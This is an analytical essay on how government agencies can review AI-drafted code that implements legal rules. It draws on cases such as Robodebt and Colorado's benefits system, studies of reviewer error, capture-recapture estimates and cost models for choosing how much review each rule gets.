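A reviewer can mark a misprinted amount as wrong because the official text gives the right one, but the text doesn't give the exact point at which a standard of living stops being minimal. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, write that people used to regard coding the law as largely a literal translation, and that researchers now question this. If two competent experts can code the same provision differently, one expert's approval shows only that the draft follows a reading that expert accepts.

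For such provisions, the review has to end in a recorded decision. For the "minimal" standard of living, the record could contain:

- the phrase and its source, including the court decision that introduced the test
- the readings that the reviewers considered, such as the poverty line or an individual assessment
- the reading they chose, the reason, and the official who had the authority to choose it
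- a case in which the readings give different results, such as a family just above the poverty line with high medical bills

The last item is easy to forget, but it gives the developer a test and shows later reviewers what the choice affects.

Sometimes the program should leave the question to a person. The copyright coders put an asterisk beside terms such as "sufficient acknowledgment" to show that a person had to interpret them. A benefits program could likewise send a case to an official when it reaches a marked term. This takes staff time, so an agency wouldn't want to do it for every disputable word.

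Any recorded reading of a law is also provisional, because courts can reject it. In Australia, an agency can't ask a court to confirm its reading in advance, because the constitution lets courts decide what a law means only when a real right or duty is in dispute.

Disagreement also affects how an agency should measure its reviewers. Suppose two lawyers separately check an AI draft and report 20 problems between them. After discussion, they agree that 14 are errors but still disagree about the other six. The agency can use the 14 to estimate what share of errors each lawyer found. If it also counts the six, it will partly be measuring how often the lawyers agree.

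### Three errors in plain sight

Reviewers also miss errors even when the right answer is obvious. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) describes asking a January 2024 version of GPT-4 to code four one-sentence rules. He ran the code, told the model about any mistakes he saw, and eventually accepted all four results. While preparing the paper, he discovered that three were wrong.

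| Rule | What the code did |
|---|---|
| Anyone who isn't wearing a tie, or who is blond, must leave the room | Required everyone to leave |
| If a manager has to do something, the manager's secretary must write it down | Gave the secretary this duty even if the other person wasn't a manager |
| A satellite must be more than 200 km from the International Space Station | Measured the distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude |

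The first rule came with four tests. In three of them the person had to leave, so code that required everyone to leave gave the right answer. The fourth person, Alice, was wearing a tie and wasn't blond, and the output wrongly required her to leave too.

The second error was even easier to see. The model had written a comment that Laura should have no duty because Dave wasn't a manager, but the program's output gave her one. In the third case, the code would treat a satellite 400 km directly above the space station as zero kilometres away, so the satellite would appear to break a rule it complied with.

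Spotting these errors doesn't require legal training. Wiles knew what the rules meant and had the outputs in front of him, but didn't compare the two carefully enough. Basili and Selby's testers often made the same mistake. An automatic comparison with the expected results would have caught the first two errors. Catching the satellite error requires a test case with a distance that the tester has worked out independently.

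This is one person's experience with an old model and four sentences, so it doesn't give an error rate. A current coding agent that runs its own tests would probably notice that Alice shouldn't have to leave. It might not notice the satellite error, because the code runs normally and returns a plausible distance.

### Colorado and Robodebt

The hand-coded rules in Colorado's benefits software and Australia's Robodebt scheme show how a misstatement of the law can get past an agency's checks.

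The Colorado Benefits Management System asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars". Escher and colleagues report that the word appears in no legal text or supplementary administrative material. Citron uses the system as one example of programmers changing the substance of rules while coding them, and so making policy without authority. Calo and Citron say in *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) that wrong rules got into benefits systems more often through mistake or inattention.

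A policy expert could have caught the question about beggars without reading any code, because it appeared on the screen. Errors inside a calculation are harder to find, especially after release. Colorado's system didn't record the facts and legal rules behind each step of its decisions, so an applicant who appealed couldn't show which step was wrong. Citron adds that hearing officers tend to assume a computer is right, and that expert testimony about the program would usually cost too much for one person's case.

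It's hard to say what the wrong rules cost. Colorado repaid $9.4 million to the federal government in 2008 because of SNAP processing errors, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). But some of those errors may have had nothing to do with misread law. The centre also describes county workers copying data by hand between screens, and a moderately complex application could take 80 screens.

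In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the software did what officials had asked for. The government looked for people who had been overpaid welfare by taking their annual income from tax records and averaging it over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits with no earnings would appear to have earned $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The scheme produced hundreds of thousands of wrong debts and led to a class-action settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. In 2023, a royal commission placed the fault in the scheme's legal basis.

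A developer who compared the Robodebt software with its specification would have approved it, and so would a policy expert who compared it with the officials' instructions. To find the error, a reviewer had to compare those instructions with the statute, and then needed the authority to stop the project. Escher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the scheme's developers could have followed standards from lawyers and state officials, but preferred an efficient design that saved the government money. If so, better detection alone wouldn't have prevented the wrong debts.

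Dividing the work between lawyers and programmers can also mean that nobody compares the code with the statute. In French agencies, according to *Catala*, lawyers write a detailed specification and programmers often code it without looking at the law. Those programmers can't tell whether the specification leaves something out, and if the lawyers never see the finished program, they can't check whether the programmers understood it.

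### Making misreadings easier to see

Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos, who worked on formal models of the GDPR, point out that legal experts have to validate the formulas but are unlikely to know the notation. They call for a validation method that lawyers and technical staff can share. One option is to write the law as plain if-then rules. The lawyers in the PROLEG work found several misreadings by checking rules in this form.

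The summary has to match the program, though. In one of the bankruptcy teams, the programmer added some messages and removed others while coding the law student's flowchart, so someone who reviewed only the flowchart would have approved something different from the finished tool. It is safer to produce the summary from the final code and redo it after every change. If a model writes the summary, somebody also has to check that it describes what the code actually does, without correcting the code's mistakes.

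Diagrams help less as rules get larger. According to Suffolk LIT Lab's teaching guide *Representing Law as Code*, a flowchart with hundreds of paths is often harder to read than the code and may be difficult for a subject expert to review. A separate table for each provision would be easier to check, as long as somebody also checks how the provisions interact. The copyright researchers found it useful to map the links between sections, definitions and court decisions.

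Worked cases also help, and the copyright researchers took some of theirs from court decisions. The bankruptcy experiment suggests adding cases where several parts of the law apply to the same person. It also suggests that experts should choose the inputs and run the tool themselves. Several law students only watched a programmer demonstrate it, and a demonstration usually shows cases the tool handles correctly.

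A citation beside each rule would have exposed the question about beggars, since the programmer would have had nothing to cite. But citations don't reveal conditions that the code omits, so the reviewer still has to check the code against the statute.

A citation can also make a wrong rule look well founded. The two teams that took their definition of undue hardship from disability law could have cited a real statute. A lawyer who opened it would have noticed that the definition referred to employers, while the tool was for people in debt, but a reviewer who only checked that every rule had a citation would have missed the error.

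*Catala*'s designers want lawyers to watch and review the programmer's work as it happens. The most successful mixed team in the bankruptcy experiment worked roughly this way, although one team is weak evidence. Close collaboration also takes time. The mixed teams averaged two hours and 44 minutes on the main task, compared with one hour and 28 minutes for a programmer alone. Because each mixed team had two people, it used nearly four times as many person-hours on average, and five of the six teams still produced a faulty tool.

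## How much review a given rule needs

An agency with hundreds of rules to code can't pair a lawyer with a programmer on every one, so it needs to know how many errors an extra check would remove. If $p$ is the share of $N$ rules that contain an error, the number of errors left after two reviews is

$$N \times p \times P(\text{both reviewers miss}).$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model drafts 1,000 rules, 100 of them faulty, and each reviewer misses half of the faulty rules. One reviewer would leave 50. If a second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's, the second would catch half of those, leaving 25.

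Reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same errors, however. If each misses a share $m$ and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the chance that both miss an error is

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m).$$

With $m = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.6$, that is $0.25 + 0.15 = 40\%$, so 40 errors remain. The second reviewer costs the same as before but removes 10 errors instead of 25.

### Choosing a different kind of check

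Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) prove in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that repeating the same check is never more effective than it would be if the repetitions missed faults independently, and is less effective whenever some faults are harder to find than others. Two different checks can be more effective than independence would predict if each is good at finding the faults the other tends to miss.

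Suppose 50 of the 100 errors are misreadings of the law and 50 are ordinary bugs. A developer misses 89% of the misreadings and 11% of the bugs, which is half of the errors overall. A policy expert also misses half, but with the two percentages reversed.

| Check added after a developer's review | Errors left |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| A second developer | 40 |
| Independently written tests that expose half of each kind | 25 |
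| A policy expert | 10 |

Nearly all of the 40 errors that two developers leave are misreadings. A third developer would remove only about five more.

The 10 in the last row is optimistic, because nobody has measured how many misreadings policy experts catch. The proof also assumes that, for any given error, whether one check catches it doesn't affect whether the other does. A policy expert who reads the developer's comments first, or works from the same model-written summary, may lose some of the advantage.

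Using a different AI model as the second reviewer helps, but less than one might hope. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a classic 1986 experiment with coding agents. The original, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson), tested whether programs that people write separately fail independently. Its 27 programmers each wrote a version of a missile-launch program, and these versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

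In the new experiment, AI agents wrote the program from the same specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 versions, 48 passed a screening test, and the researchers ran those on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been unrelated. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

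Taking the majority answer of three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. If the versions had failed independently, the majority answer would have averaged less than one failure. An agency could cheaply have three models write code for the same rule, then ask a lawyer to review the passages where they disagree. But the models may well agree on a wrong reading of an ambiguous passage, and a statute doesn't come with the worked examples that these agents received.

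The number of errors is also an incomplete measure because, as Littlewood and colleagues point out, a check can be good at finding faults that hardly ever matter. Suppose nine errors each affect 10 people and a tenth affects 10,000. A reviewer who finds only those nine detects 90% of the errors but prevents fewer than 1% of the wrong decisions. An agency should therefore weight each error by the number of people it affects.

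### Planting known errors

To use any of these formulas, an agency has to estimate the share of errors its reviewers miss. It can plant known errors in a draft and measure what share the reviewers find, which also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors (60%) and nine real ones, the draft probably had about $9/0.6 = 15$ real errors, which leaves six. But with only 20 planted errors, the number left could plausibly be anywhere from two to 16.

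The choice of planted errors matters even more. Suppose ten are wrong amounts and ten are missing exceptions, and reviewers find all the amounts but only two of the exceptions. Their overall rate is still 60%. If four-fifths of a model's real errors are missing exceptions, however, they will find only

$$0.2 \times 100\% + 0.8 \times 20\% = 36\%.$$

An agency could plant errors that models have made, such as the false end dates in the French drafts or "and" in place of "or", and report how often reviewers catch each kind. Someone outside the review should keep the list of planted errors. After the exercise, that person should return to the clean copy and apply only the corrections of real errors, so that no planted error affects an applicant.

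### Comparing what two reviewers find

Two reviewers who work separately can estimate the number of remaining errors without planting any. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then counting the marked ones in a second catch. Researchers first applied this method, called capture-recapture, to software inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

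Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 10 of the second's 15, or two-thirds. If 20 is two-thirds of all the errors, the total is

$$\hat N = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30.$$

Together they found 25 different errors, so an estimated five are unseen.

The true number of errors is higher than this estimate if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, because both lists then consist mostly of easy errors and overlap more. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2000) tested such estimates on requirements documents with a known number of defects. With two inspectors, an estimator based on the same assumptions as this formula was typically 45% too low. If the estimate here were also 45% too low, there would be about 54 errors in total,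 with 29 unseen instead of five.

Scaling up every estimate doesn't solve the problem, because the shortfall varied too much from one document to another. Briand and colleagues consider the estimates too inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. For four or more, they recommend the jackknife estimator, which allows some errors to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it adds to the errors found a share of those that only one person noticed. If four reviewers find 25 errors, eight of which only one of them noticed, the estimate is

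$$25 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times 8 = 31.$$

Few agencies can routinely spare four policy experts to review one rule. But an agency could occasionally have four experts review each draft in a small sample, to learn how much its usual reviewers miss.

Capture-recapture can also overestimate the number of errors when the two reviewers have different knowledge. If a developer finds 20 errors, a policy expert finds 15, and only two are the same, the formula gives a total of 150. But the overlap may be small only because the developer was looking for bugs and the policy expert for misreadings of the law. An agency should therefore use two reviewers of the same kind for the estimate, even though a mixed pair is better for finding errors.

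A shared AI review causes the opposite problem, because the reviewers' findings overlap when they start from the same list. Suppose both accept the same 12 errors from a model's list and each adds three different ones. The formula gives a total of $15 \times 15 / 12 \approx 19$ errors, and they have found 18, so the review looks almost complete even if many errors remain.

### When a faster draft saves anything

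Suppose a rule takes $h$ hours to code by hand. An AI draft needs $v$ hours of review beyond what hand-written code would get, reviewers find a share $d$ of the faulty drafts, and each takes $c$ hours to repair. The draft saves staff time if

$$h > v + p\,d\,c.$$

In this invented example, an agency has 1,000 AI-written drafts, 100 of them faulty, and can review them carefully or quickly. Hand-coding takes two hours, about as long as a page of law takes in France, and each repair takes three hours.

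| | Careful review | Quick review |
|---|---|---|
| Extra review time per rule | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Faulty drafts found | 90 | 50 |
| Total review and repair | 1,270 hours | 650 hours |
| Saving compared with 2,000 hours by hand | 730 hours | 1,350 hours |
| Faulty rules left | 10 | 50 |

The quick review seems to save more partly because reviewers don't have to repair the errors they miss. It saves 620 more hours than the careful review, worth about $80,000 at $130 an hour, but leaves 40 more faulty rules. The agency saves money overall only if those 40 rules cost less than about $2,000 each on average. A rule that wrongly takes $100 from each of 20 households reaches that figure.

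The careful review takes longer than coding by hand if more than 37% of drafts are faulty. In the Dutch permit experiment, two-thirds of the rules tested had no completely correct draft among the five. At that error rate, reviewing and repairing a draft would take about 2.8 hours. However, some of the mismatches came from quirks in the official models, and a current AI model would probably make fewer mistakes.

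*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026 and found that code got less review as AI increased output. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many changes a month as in early 2025. When developers are compared with colleagues in the same months, the estimated increase from AI itself is smaller, at about 1.46 times.

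The company made 3.1 times as many changes as before but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of changes that a colleague reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. These figures imply that about nine times as many changes went without a colleague's review. Automatic reviews covered 84% of changes by the end.

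The company still accepted about the same share of changes and didn't undo a larger share of them, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But if reviewers become more lenient, the acceptance rate can stay the same while the code gets worse, and developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem.

Benefits agencies may also gain less speed than this company did. When its developers started using AI, output rose by 44% in newer code but by 12% in code collections from before 2022, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. Many benefits systems are much older than 2022.

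It isn't clear whether AI-written changes take reviewers longer. At this company, they took about 20% longer to go from a colleague's first review to approval. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes went through faster than people's on average, although changes from four of the five agents received more comments. Fast approval can mean that nobody else reviewed the change. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the accepted changes that people made with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

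Reviewers are giving less attention to hand-written code as well as AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that across 224 organisations with AI projects, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for all types of change, including those with no trace of AI. An agency that has a model draft its new rules may therefore also review its hand-written ones less carefully.

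Government developers report saving time with AI coding assistants. The UK's Government Digital Service ran a trial of these tools in more than 50 public bodies from November 2024 to February 2025. Its report, *AI coding assistant trial* (2025), gives an average saving of 56 minutes a day, about an eighth of a standard working day, based on 424 survey responses. Writing code or analysis accounted for 24 of those minutes, and reviewing it accounted for 21.

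The Government Digital Service warns that participants may have overestimated the time they saved or counted the same minutes under two tasks. Users of GitHub Copilot, the main assistant in the trial, accepted only 15.8% of the lines it suggested. The trial didn't measure errors, so the 21 minutes saved on review could reflect more efficient reviewing or less thorough checking. For legal code, an agency could use the 24 minutes saved on writing for more review. If a careful inspection covers 200 lines in two hours, that is enough time for about 40 lines.

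### Matching the review to the rule

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* advises organisations to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, but leaves open how to divide reviewers' attention. An agency could start with four questions about each rule, although nobody has tested this approach:

- How many people does the rule affect?
- How much money or help could each of them wrongly lose or receive?
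- Can the agency undo a mistake? It can pay a late benefit with interest, but it can't put back a felled tree or give someone the operation they needed last year.
- Could two competent lawyers read the text differently?

The first three factors help estimate how much harm an error would do. The fourth affects who can find the error, because neither a developer nor a test can settle what an ambiguous phrase means.

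In a yearly update that raises an income threshold, a wrong figure might cost 100,000 households $5 a month for three months before anyone corrected it, or $1.5 million in total. If one person enters the new figure and gets it wrong 1% of the time, the expected loss is $15,000. If a second person also enters it from the official table, and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong once in 10,000 updates, which reduces the expected loss to $150. Having a policy expert spend another hour on the code, with a 50% chance of finding the error, would then save $75 on average but cost $130.

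Both people would miss a misprint in the official table, like the one in the French order, so the agency could have the software flag any amount that changes by more than, say, 10%. The agency should also test incomes just below, at and just above the threshold, and confirm that nothing else in the program has changed.

Suppose a new law exempts anyone who "regularly" cares for a disabled relative from a work requirement for health insurance. The exemption applies to 2,000 people, and a misreading would cost each of them $400 a month in cover for three months, or $2.4 million in total. That is similar to the sum for the threshold, but the law doesn't define "regularly", and there is no official table of right answers. If the chance of a misreading is still 10% after developer review and testing, the expected loss is $240,000. A policy-expert review that halves that chance would cut the expected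 loss by $120,000, and would cost only $5,200 even if it took 40 hours.

These sums leave out the harm of missed treatment, which a later payment can't undo. For the exemption, a policy expert should therefore write the test cases before seeing the draft, and an authorized official should decide what "regularly" means. Agency staff could also check every refusal by hand for the first few months.

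Extending this to other kinds of rule gives four levels of review.

| Kind of rule | Review | View it favours |
|---|---|---|
| New amount or date in an existing rule | Second person enters it separately, automatic tests, no expert reading of the code | Tests in place of reading |
| Clear text with complicated arithmetic or links to other benefits | Developer review, and tests whose expected results a policy expert has worked out | Mostly tests, with some expert review |
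| New exemption or disputed wording | Full developer and policy-expert review, and a recorded decision on each open question | Expert review of the draft |
| Open standard where a wrong refusal is hard to undo | Program collects the facts but can't refuse anyone, and an official decides | Distrust of human checks as a safeguard |

The last row follows from Green's doubt that officials can reliably correct a machine's recommendation, so the program doesn't give them one.

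Dividing the work this way doesn't have to take more staff. Suppose an agency has 3,000 hours to review 1,000 rules. If it treats them all alike, each rule gets three hours, even a new exemption. But if 800 of the rules are updates that need half an hour each, and 150 are clear but complicated rules that need four hours each, those 950 rules take 1,000 hours. That leaves 2,000 hours for the remaining 50 rules, or 40 hours each.

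The main risk is assigning a rule the wrong level of review. A contractor with a deadline has a reason to call a change a routine update, so someone else should classify it. Software can check that an update changes only values in a list of amounts and dates. If the update also changes a condition, such as "below 20,000" to "20,000 or less", a policy expert should review it.

The agency should also give a random sample of the lightly checked rules a full review. If reviewers find no errors in a sample of 60, the agency can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all such rules are wrong, provided the reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, the limit is about 10%. An error in the sample would be a reason to check the other rules of that kind more thoroughly.
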